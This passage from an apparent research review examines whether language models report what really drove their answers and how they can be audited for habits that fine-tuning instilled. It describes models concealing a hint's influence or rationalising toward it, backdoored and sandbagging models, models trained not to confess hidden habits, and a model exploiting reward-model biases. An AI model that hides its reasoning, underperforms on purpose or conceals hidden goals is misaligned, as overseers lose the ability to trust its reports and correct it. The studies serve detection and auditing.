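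Whether a model states what influenced its answer also depends on where it finds the information. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence appeared in identical wording either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. When it came from the tool, every model stated less often that it was tailoring its answer, with drops of 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also stated this less often when it had to infer the user's views from raw emails or notes instead of reading a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between message and tool.

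The individual rates in this study call for some caution. Between 43 and 58 per cent of the answers took the user's side, and since each question had two sides, some would probably have done so anyway. Where the evidence did not influence an answer, the model had nothing to disclose. Coincidence is less likely to explain why the same words led to less disclosure when they appeared in a different place.

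### Omission and falsehood

Tests with planted hints show that unaided explanations often omit something that changed the answer, though in Young's tests most of the reasoning did acknowledge the hint. Even an accurate acknowledgement is weak evidence of introspection. The hint is in the prompt, so anyone who read the prompt and saw the wrong answer could guess that the hint had influenced it, and a model may be making the same guess.

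In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that many supposedly unfaithful explanations are only incomplete, because no short account can cover so much parallel computation. They sampled explanations repeatedly from three small models and counted how often at least one in a batch mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and batches of 16, the rate was nearly 90 per cent for one model and below 50 per cent for the other two. Larger batches made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, which they take as a sign of genuine unfaithfulness.

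Their figure of 90 per cent could arise even if most explanations omit the hint. If each has a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent. A user who reads only one explanation would still usually learn nothing about the hint.

They are right that an omission need not make the rest of an explanation false. They found that an unmentioned hint can change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer. In that case the reasoning did help to produce the answer, but it leaves out why it took the direction it did. A doctor who wants to know whether her hunch swayed the diagnosis needs that missing information.

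### Carrying the one

A model can also give a false explanation of the computation itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the model, replacing its MLP layers with 30 million components called *features*. Many features respond to a recognizable concept, such as a number that ends in 9. For a given prompt, the researchers could graph which features activated which others on the way to the output.

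The graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answered 95.

When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this longer conversation and found that it used the same features, so the planned follow-up question had not switched it to another method.

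The reply describes a correct way to get 95, but not the way the model got it. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mismatch to models learning to do things and learning to explain them in different ways. When a training text contains "36 + 59 = 95", training favours any weights that make 95 more probable, whatever method they implement. When a text contains someone's explanation of a sum, training favours weights that predict that person's words. People describe carrying because they learned it at school. Training doesn't compare the explanation with the model's own method in either case.

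This is a single sum, so we can't infer from it how often such explanations are wrong. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The model could have done some carrying that the method missed. The evidence is better for the path that handles last digits, because the researchers intervened on it in the original model. The same 6-plus-9 feature was active when the model predicted the year 1995 in a journal citation, and replacing it with a 9-plus-9 feature changed the prediction to 1998.

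The researchers also found the model reasoning backwards. They gave it a problem that required finding the cosine of 23423 and multiplying it by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine. The graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to get this number, though its written answer made 0.8 look like a step towards the result. Suppressing the features for 4 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one.

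Later training can change how a model explains its answers as well as how it chooses them. Dhoot and colleagues compared several stages in the training of OLMo 3, an open model with public checkpoints. After fine-tuning on example responses, the model followed planted hints 19 per cent of the time and, after a correction for chance, concealed the hint's influence in 43 per cent of those cases. It would often work out the right answer, notice that the hint disagreed, and write that it would follow the hint anyway. The next stage trained it to prefer some responses over others. It then followed hints only 15 per cent of the time but concealed their influence in 57 per cent of those cases, often by reworking its argument until it reached the hinted answer. Developers who measured only how often the model followed hints would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in concealment. The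 result may not carry over to other models.

### When the model needs the written reasoning

If a model can find its answer in a single run through its layers, the text it then writes may play no part in producing that answer. But a model that can't solve a problem in one run can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step, as a person does with long division on paper, because the text is part of the input for every later token. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that in such cases the reasoning has to appear in the text, because the model has no other way to do it. They call this chain of thought as computation, in contrast to chain of thought as rationalization.

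They tested the idea on Google's Gemini models with hints that required working out, and Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test on their eleven models. One such hint defines the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for its place in the alphabet, counting from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing that by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which means option C. For most models, silent following dropped almost to the level without a hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed these hints often, but almost always showed the working. The clearest exception to the drop was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 percentage points, on a somewhat different kind of hint. The experiment doesn't show whether the other models couldn't decode the hints silently or were less inclined to use them.

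*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports a larger test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR gave models clues to mathematics problems they could not otherwise solve, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Among 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. To get enough usable runs, METR had to use an unnatural prompt that made the models rely on the clues, and this prompt might also have encouraged the models to mention them.

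METR's criterion also allows the reasoning to misstate where the steps came from. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the reasoning includes every major step, even though it gives a false account of why the model took them. Under a stricter criterion that required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even when the clues were complex.

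A reader may be able to detect the real cause anyway. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the written solution but not the clue, and had it judge whether the solver had used one. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that did not. It did almost as well with clues so simple that the solvers did not need to write anything about them. This is promising for monitoring models, but it is not self-explanation, because the detector infers the cause from the text rather than the solver stating it.

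How much a model needs to write also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared how accurately models could decode various hints with and without written reasoning. For hints that involved multiplying large numbers, most models did far worse without it. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by 44 to 56 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell by at most 12. In these tests, models usually wrote out the steps even when they didn't need to. As models become able to do more in a single run, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning.

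## Models trained into a known habit and asked to describe it

A model that names a hint in its prompt as the cause of its answer may only be guessing, as any reader could. Researchers can avoid this by putting the cause in the weights. They fine-tune a model on many examples of a habit without naming it, then ask the model about itself in a new conversation that contains none of the examples. They know the correct answer because they chose the habit, and the model can't get it from the prompt.

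Jan Betley and colleagues introduced this design in January 2025, in *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned some models to take risks and others to avoid them. A risk-taking model might learn to prefer a 50 per cent chance of a large reward to a smaller but certain one, from examples that did not identify the risky option. When the researchers asked such a model how it was predisposed to choose between lotteries, it would answer "Risk-seeking". Training models in opposite directions is a useful control, because if both groups described themselves in the same way, one group would be wrong.

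Other models learned to write insecure code or to play a game called Make Me Say. In the game, the model has to get someone to say a target word, such as "ring", without saying it itself or letting the person guess its aim. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated all three experiments on open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the code model "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and asked the game model to name a film whose title contained the word it wanted the user to say. They classed all the answers about risk as self-aware, 82 per cent of those about insecure code and about 70 per cent of those about the game. The film titles are the more impressive result, since a model can easily guess right when a question offers two options.

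### Preferences that nobody could guess

"Risk-seeking" describes a broad tendency in a word. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report something much more detailed. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made a different kind of choice, so that Macbeth always chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A character's score for an option was

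U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes, rescaled to a common range, and w₁ to w₅ are the character's weights. (These weights are preferences, not the network's own weights.) The character took the option with the higher score.

Suppose for simplicity that Macbeth cares about only two attributes, with a weight of −40 for floor area and 100 for ceiling height. Condo A has 0.9 for area and 0.3 for height, and condo B has 0.2 and 0.6. A's total is −36 + 30 = −6 and B's is −8 + 60 = 52, so he picks B. A training example would contain the two condos and his choice, but not the weights.

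Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character. To measure what the models had learned, they had them make 50 new choices per character and found the weights v that best predicted those choices in a logistic regression:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ vᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)))

Here P(A) is the probability of choosing option A, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of attribute i for the two options. The measured weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had largely learned the preferences.

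In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models new pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, but not which option they would choose. They averaged ten reports for each character. The reported weights correlated with the measured weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people like in a condo can't explain the result. GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the measured weights, which is far better than chance but not accurate enough to rely on for any single attribute.

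The models weren't shown their own choices when they reported their weights, but they may have computed those choices internally. A model could pick condo B, notice that B has higher ceilings, and report that it cares about ceilings. One such report would give little information about five weights, but an average over ten different pairs would give much more. If the differences between options follow a bell curve, a model that always chose according to its true weights and reported only in this way would reach a correlation of about 0.77 between its averaged reports and those weights. Researchers could test how much the models rely on this method by checking whether the reported weights shift with the options shown.

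Models don't seem to become able to describe a habit automatically when they learn it. Atkinson and colleagues used the same design, and early in training their washing-machine model chose well but reported poorly on how it chose. When the model could write out its reasoning before reporting, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training, perhaps because it could try out some choices in writing and draw conclusions from them.

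### Practice at reporting

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report their weights, using the correct weights for 50 of the characters as example answers. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. The correlation between reported and measured weights rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation they know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

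Training the models to report their weights also improved their reports about preferences that nobody had instilled. The researchers introduced 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing between breakfast cereals, and measured the weights the models used when choosing for them, without training the models on those choices. After the models practiced reporting, the correlation between reported and measured weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

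This transfer is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result for random preferences. A model that has no instruction about Jean Valjean's cereals will probably choose by common sense, and it can use the same common sense to guess how much weight it gives each attribute. The practice may have taught it to express such guesses better on a scale from −100 to 100. If so, another model with the same practice should report the first model's weights about as well.

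Other attempts at this kind of training have been less successful. *Strangers to Themselves* describes models fine-tuned on records of their own behaviour, such as how often they abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The models got better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on, but the gains did not transfer broadly. The training also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before it. These results are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues, who tested transfer only to new choices in the same format, with two options, five attributes and the same scale.

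### A habit in a single vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices with an adapter on one layer. The adapter did nearly the same thing to every input, although an adapter can in principle treat each one differently. They recorded what it added to the activations at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson, then compared the 40 additions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly every pair was close to 1 or −1, so the additions lay along almost the same line.

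The adapter was therefore acting much like a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Wang and colleagues then replaced the adapter with a steering vector, which they trained by gradient descent while leaving all the model's weights unchanged. They added it at the last token before the answer. With this vector, the model chose as intended and described its attitude to risk at least as accurately as it had with the adapter. The ten tokens that the safe adapter's vector favoured most included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce", but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

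Bozoukov and colleagues extended this to insecure code and Make Me Say, and reduced the adapter to the smallest possible size. With a rank of 1, its two matrices are a single column b and a single row a, and the layer computes

W′x = Wx + b(a·x)

Since a·x is a number, this adapter can only add a multiple of b. They attached one to a single layer and compared it with much larger adapters on every layer and with two kinds of steering vector. The table shows the share of answers they classed as self-aware.

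| What produces the habit | Risky choices | Insecure code | Target word "ring" | Target word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapters on every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter's effects | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The reported results cover only the best layer for each task, which makes the small adapter look slightly better than it is. A single vector can replace this adapter, which is not very surprising because the adapter only adds multiples of one vector. It is more surprising that such a small change is enough to make a model both write insecure code and say that it does.

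Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors are specific to each habit. Cosine similarities between risk vectors and code vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. When they applied a vector for one habit and asked about the other, only 10 to 22 per cent of answers counted as self-aware. A risk vector was hardly weaker after they removed everything it shared with the code vectors. The researchers suggest that models adopt a separate "self-aware persona" for each context and have no unified self-awareness.

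This goes beyond the evidence. A vector for risk and a vector for insecure code represent different things, so we would expect them to differ even if the same mechanism turned both into self-descriptions. The results do count against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a general self-awareness vector.

### Stored, read or pushed

There are at least three explanations of how a model fine-tuned on a habit can correctly report it. Training might have stored a description in the model, such as "I take risks", or the model might read its own internal state when asked. Or training might have strengthened a general representation of risk that makes the model both choose gambles and use words like "bold", about itself or anything else.

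Betley and colleagues said they could not tell whether the model introspects when asked or whether training produced the habit and the report separately. Morris and Plunkett (2025) described the general problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Causal bypassing occurs when an intervention changes both an internal state and the report about it, but the report doesn't depend on the state. One example would be training that gives a model a habit and separately stores a description of it.

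In the risk experiment, the model is unlikely to have stored a description of its habit separately from the habit itself. Wang and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a steering vector, which was rewarded for producing certain choices and not for encoding a statement about the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey infers that this kind of self-awareness comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism.

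But a single push towards a concept could change both the model's behaviour and its answers about itself, which would explain the vector results just as well. The vector is active while the model answers questions about itself, so a vector that makes the model favour gambles may also make it favour the word "risk" when a question offers "risk or safety". Wang and colleagues propose something similar. In their hypothesis, the original model already represents the concept, many of its circuits use that representation, and training steers the activations towards it. Asking the model about other people would be one way to check. If the vector also made the model describe a cautious accountant as a gambler, its description of itself would be poor evidence of self-knowledge.

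### Shared weights in the preference experiments

A single push can't explain how models report random preferences, because they have 500 weights to report, five for each of 100 characters. To describe the preferences of one character, such as Macbeth, a model must use information specific to him. Either training stored his preferences twice, once for choosing and once for describing, or both tasks use the same stored preferences.

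Atkinson and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. They built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned a new character's preferences from the same data and chose well, but only one reported those preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the new adapter contributed to choices and to reports. The cosine similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. They also kept only the adapter matrices that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

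This is hard to reconcile with two separate copies and suggests that accurate reports use much of what drives the choices. The same weights could still feed both tasks in parallel, as in the three-weight network that makes a choice and a report, so the model may not be monitoring how it chooses. The two groups' similarity scores overlap, so the method can't show that an individual model's report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator".

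They also found that how accurately a model reports a preference depends on where in the network the preference takes effect. In the accurate reporters, choices and reports both depended most on layer 38 of 64. In the others, reports still depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49. If a preference takes effect at layer 49, the computation that prepares the report may already have happened. To test this, they used a smaller, 40-layer model that had failed to report accurately when they trained all its layers. It reported far better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers never had this effect. So two models can learn the same habit from the same examples, but only one may be able to describe it, depending on where the change ends up.

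The long delay between learning to choose and learning to report may not be general. When Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, accurate reports either developed along with the choices or did not develop at all.

### Where habits and reports come apart

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that, in models with no special training in risk, a vector that changes a model's behavior often doesn't change what the model says about itself. Four open-weight models played two games in which a player can keep turning over cards or pumping up a balloon for a larger reward, at the risk of losing it. The models also answered questionnaires about personality and risk, and the researchers added the same vectors to the activations in both settings. If a common push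 explained every accurate report, a vector that changed behavior in the games should also have changed the questionnaire answers.

Vectors derived from a model's own choices in a game changed how it played but hardly affected its questionnaire answers. Vectors derived from descriptions of people, such as someone who seeks thrills and adventure, had a clear effect in 31 of 40 tests with questionnaires but in none of 40 tests with games. Combining one vector of each kind with opposite signs could make a model describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse. This worked in 69 to 89 per cent of attempts, depending on the model.

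These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose vector changed both choices and reports. The training examples may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used many scenarios that had only risk in common, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues took each vector from a single game. Vectors from one game kept only 7 per cent of their effect in the other, so they may have encoded something closer to "turn over more cards" than "take risks". Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning like that of Betley and colleagues may strengthen an otherwise weak link between behaviour and self-description.

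A habit that appears only under certain conditions is also harder to report. Betley and colleagues gave some models a backdoor by training them to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger, and found that the models could report having one. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce this. Their models learned the backdoor almost perfectly but were worse at reporting it than the original model. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained three models on narrow data that led to broader bad habits, such as slipping poison into fish recipes. None reported its habit correctly when asked general questions until the researchers attached an adapter trained for reporting.

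These failures are consistent with both a common push and a reading of the present state. A habit triggered by a fish recipe may not be active when someone asks a general question about the model, so the model would have nothing to read and nothing would push its answer. A stored description should still be available, but the model might not express it. Kutsyk and Zieliński think chat training makes models fall back on standard claims about being helpful and harmless.

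Another way to test for a stored description is to change the habit again and see whether the model still reports the old one. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions. This can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training makes a model harmful in many unrelated situations. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers to the same questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmful behaviour rose from 0.07 in the original models to 0.71 after the first fine-tuning, then fell to 0.43 after the second. The models' ratings of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.62, then fell to 0.14.

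After the second round of training, the self-ratings recovered more than the behaviour did, especially in the two smaller models. A permanent stored description would have stayed at its old value. Someone who relied on the ratings would have overestimated how well the second round worked. However, the two scales are not strictly comparable, because the harm score used only the worst of ten answers to each question.

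The training on wrong answers also makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that has learned to answer falsely might call itself harmful only because it takes "harmless" to be the correct answer. Its reply would then be true by accident. This can't be the whole explanation, since models trained on insecure code also gave themselves worse ratings, averaging 0.36.

### Removing the habit without touching the report

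The most direct test would remove a habit and leave everything else in the network unchanged. Researchers could try to find the point where a risk vector starts to affect choices and block its influence only there. A stored description would stay the same, and so would a report that came from a common push, because the vector would still affect the words the model uses to describe itself. If the report changed to match the new behaviour, it would have to depend on the process that makes the choices. Adding questions about other people, which a common push should also affect, would separate all three explanations.

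Researchers can't yet change a model's internal state precisely enough to rule out the change affecting the model's report by another path. Morris and Plunkett argue that this limits tests of introspection, because researchers have to rely on intuition about whether that could have happened. They think it matters for safety whether a report depends on the state it describes, because training can't store a description of how a model will behave in every new situation. A report that does depend on that state would be more likely to stay accurate in new situations.

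## Adapters trained to put weight changes into words

The doctor who asks whether recent fine-tuning made the model more inclined to defer to her is asking about a weight difference. Fine-tuned models often answer such questions badly, even about habits that appeared throughout their training examples, so researchers have begun to train models to answer them. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as correctly answering a question in ordinary language about how a model M and its fine-tuned version M′ differ, given both models.

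Nobody knows how to translate an arbitrary weight difference into a description, but producing a weight difference from a description only takes fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore make thousands of fine-tuned models with known descriptions and use them as training data.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning. It has four steps:

1. Choose a habit and write down its description y, such as "basketball".
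2. Have a language model generate conversations that display the habit, and fine-tune M on them.
3. Repeat this for many habits, always starting from M, to get models M₁ to Mₙ with descriptions y₁ to yₙ.
4. Train one more adapter, A, so that attaching it to any of these models makes that model give its own description when asked.

The last step minimizes the loss

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q; Mᵢ ⊕ A)

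where q is the question, ⊕ means attaching an adapter, and P is the probability that the combined model gives to the correct description. This is the ordinary next-token loss, added up over the tokens of the description. Training adjusts only A and leaves the fine-tuned models as they are. Since every model gets the same question and the same adapter, only the weight difference can make one model answer "basketball" and another "opera".

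In their first test, Goel and colleagues trained each model to show its habit only after a trigger. One model mentioned the NBA, the American basketball league, only if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is 432" followed by three more digits. They made 4,760 such models, each with its own topic and a rank-1 adapter, then trained A on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. They asked "What topic were you trained on?" without the trigger, and another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the true topic. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average score was 4.76 with A and 1.21 without it. Asking the models 20 varied questions without A, and having another model guess the topic from the replies, raised the average only to 1.38.

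The adapter thus revealed behaviors that the conversation had not triggered. It still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger absent from the models it was trained on. It also worked on higher-rank weight changes, though less well when fine-tuning had adjusted all of this model's weights.

The second test asked for a full sentence. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100 news stories that all expanded on one headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, but they kept the headline itself out of the stories. They trained a new adapter on 8,760 of these models and asked 100 others which headline they had been trained on. The adapter did well again, but neither adapter was any use for the other task:

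| Adapter | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter had learned to report one kind of change. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small size and low variety of their training sets, and suggest that larger sets might produce a more general ability.

They also trained an adapter to name the trigger's three-digit code instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test codes right with any of the five models, about the same as random guessing. They compare the problem to a program that prints "yes" only if the user enters the right password, which it stores in scrambled form. Anyone who reads the program can see that it might print "yes", but not what to type. Similarly, a model may be able to reveal a habit by partly activating it, but naming the trigger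 would require working backwards through whatever detects it. They admit that this explanation is partly speculation.

### More habits and a larger model

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, scaled up the method. They used Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it into several hundred models from eight families of behaviour:

| Family | Models | Example |
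|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when fixing spelling |
| Simple rules | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Obscured harmful habits | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence and also has distracting quirks |
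| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only if given a password |

An adapter trained in this way can report habits that a model does not have. To discourage this, Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage that used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. They held back a tenth of the fine-tuned models from the first stage, used the adapter to generate reports about them, and had another language model grade each report from 1 to 10. They then paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least 2 points lower. Other pairs contrasted the true description with one of an unrelated habit. This stage made correct reports more common, both for familiar kinds of habit and for new ones.

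Larger models benefited more from an adapter. In tests on new models from familiar families, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7 per cent with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 77.3 per cent with a 14-billion-parameter one. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10 per cent at every size. More varied training data also helped with familiar families, but much less with unfamiliar models, where the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose to only 10.0 per cent and then levelled off.

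### Finding hidden habits

The unfamiliar models came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing methods of uncovering hidden behaviour. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 worrying habits, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Half of the models learned their habit from example conversations and half from documents describing it, such as fictional evaluation reports. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess. The models that had learned from documents still confessed more readily than the others, as we would expect if the documents had left a stored description of the habit.

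Sheshadri and colleagues test a method by giving it as a tool to an *investigator agent*, a language model that also chats with the target model. The agent submits ten guesses about the target's hidden habit and succeeds if any is right. Shenoy and colleagues report that the agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs with their adapter and 53 per cent with the next-best tool. The gap may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for a tool that has another model write many text openings for the target to continue. With no extra tool, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs, so some of the adapter's successes probably came from ordinary questioning.

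The adapter also helped to identify models that researchers had covertly fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

The adapter was less successful with a model that had many habits serving a single aim. Earlier researchers had trained this model to exploit the biases of a *reward model*, a network that scores answers during training. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of 52 such habits with the adapter, compared with 2 without it, but its answers never mentioned the aim of getting high scores. This may be because the adapter's training paired each model with a description of one habit, never with the goal behind several.

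Adapters are also worse at reporting habits that the starting model already had. Shenoy and colleagues started with two AuditBench models, fine-tuned each into many variants with other habits, and trained an adapter to report only the added habits. When they asked the starting models about themselves, 8 and 10 per cent of the reports mentioned the original habit. When they introduced the same habits after training the adapter, the figures were 22 and 26 per cent.

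This drop makes sense because a habit that every training model shares can't help the adapter tell them apart, and none of the correct answers mentioned it. Shenoy and colleagues were more surprised that the adapter reported such habits at all, since direct questioning hadn't revealed the habit in either model. Still, the method is better suited to checking what fine-tuning changed than to finding out what the model was like before.

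### Side effects that nobody chose

A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service dialogues may accidentally make it more willing to help with fraud. Nobody would have written down this change in advance, so a label for it has to come from measurement. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues downloaded adapters for 213 fine-tuned models from the public site Hugging Face, with purposes ranging from medical questions to talking like a pirate. They gave the models 1,523 prompts from safety benchmarks in 13 categories, and another language model scored each reply from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance with a harmful request.

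The change in each category is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original model's. If the average for fraud rose from 1.5 to 2.2, for example, the change would be 0.7, and the correct report would be "substantially riskier". Changes from 0.08 up to 0.6 count as "slightly riskier" and smaller ones as "largely unchanged". The same thresholds apply to changes in the safer direction. On average, the models became riskier in many categories but safer on copyright.

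Yoshida and colleagues also redesigned the adapter. Suppose that a layer receives x, its original weights are W, and the fine-tuning adapter contributes Δh. With a standard introspection adapter attached, the layer computes

h = Wx + Δh + BAx

The last term depends on x alone. This adapter never receives Δh as an input, although x already contains the effects of fine-tuning in earlier layers. The new *delta-aware* adapter takes in the two contributions separately:

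h = Wx + B[A₁(Wx); A₂(Δh)]

After a rescaling step, the thin matrices A₁ and A₂ compress the original output and the change, and B combines the results. The adapter can therefore process what fine-tuning added at this layer before that addition mixes with everything else.

Yoshida and colleagues trained both kinds of adapter on nine of the categories and most of the models, then tested them on new models, new categories, or both. They compared the adapters with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the fine-tuned model's activations. The table shows averages of accuracy and of macro-F1, a measure that weights every label equally.

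| New in the test | Always the most common label | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| Both | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

The delta-aware adapter has the clearest advantage when both the model and the category are new, but even there it can be barely better than always giving the most common answer. With Gemma models, it chose correctly between "safer", "riskier" and "unchanged" 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 51.0 per cent for that baseline. The probe did better than both adapters on new categories, but it can only output labels, not the written accounts that adapters can produce. When Yoshida and colleagues asked for reports of 200 to 300 words, both adapters clearly improved on the unaided models in every test, and the delta-aware one did best.

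### What drives the verdict

To find out which parts of the network determine these reports, Yoshida and colleagues used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They chose pairs of fine-tuned models of which one had become safer in some category and the other riskier. They gave both models the same question and the same beginning of an answer, "I became slightly". Then they copied the output of one component from the donor model into the target model and measured

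R = (m_patched − m_target) / (m_donor − m_target)

where m is the log probability of "safer" minus that of "riskier". R is 0 if the copy has no effect and 1 if it moves the target all the way to the donor's verdict.

The largest effects came from the original weights' outputs in the MLPs of late layers, just before the model produced "safer" or "riskier". Both models have the same original weights, so these outputs can differ only because their inputs differ. Fine-tuning had changed the activations in earlier layers, and the late layers converted that change into an answer.

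Goel and colleagues left open whether their adapter interprets weights or activations. This result suggests that it interprets activations, at least in Yoshida and colleagues' task. Copying only Δh at a single layer had a larger and more consistent effect with the delta-aware adapter than with the standard one, as intended. The experiment covered only ten pairs, all chosen because both models had answered correctly however the researchers worded the question, so it can't explain the many wrong reports.

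### Self-explanation or decoding

When one of these systems gives an accurate report, the fine-tuned model may already have been able to describe itself, and the adapter only prompted it to do so. Alternatively, the adapter may have learned to decode changes in activations into descriptions.

Shenoy and colleagues favour the first interpretation. A rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9 per cent of the full adapter's performance in a 14-billion-parameter model, and adding one fixed vector more than doubled the rate of correct reports. The vector is the same for every fine-tuned model, so it can't contain a table that matches hundreds of changes to their descriptions. The model's own layers must be doing most of the matching.

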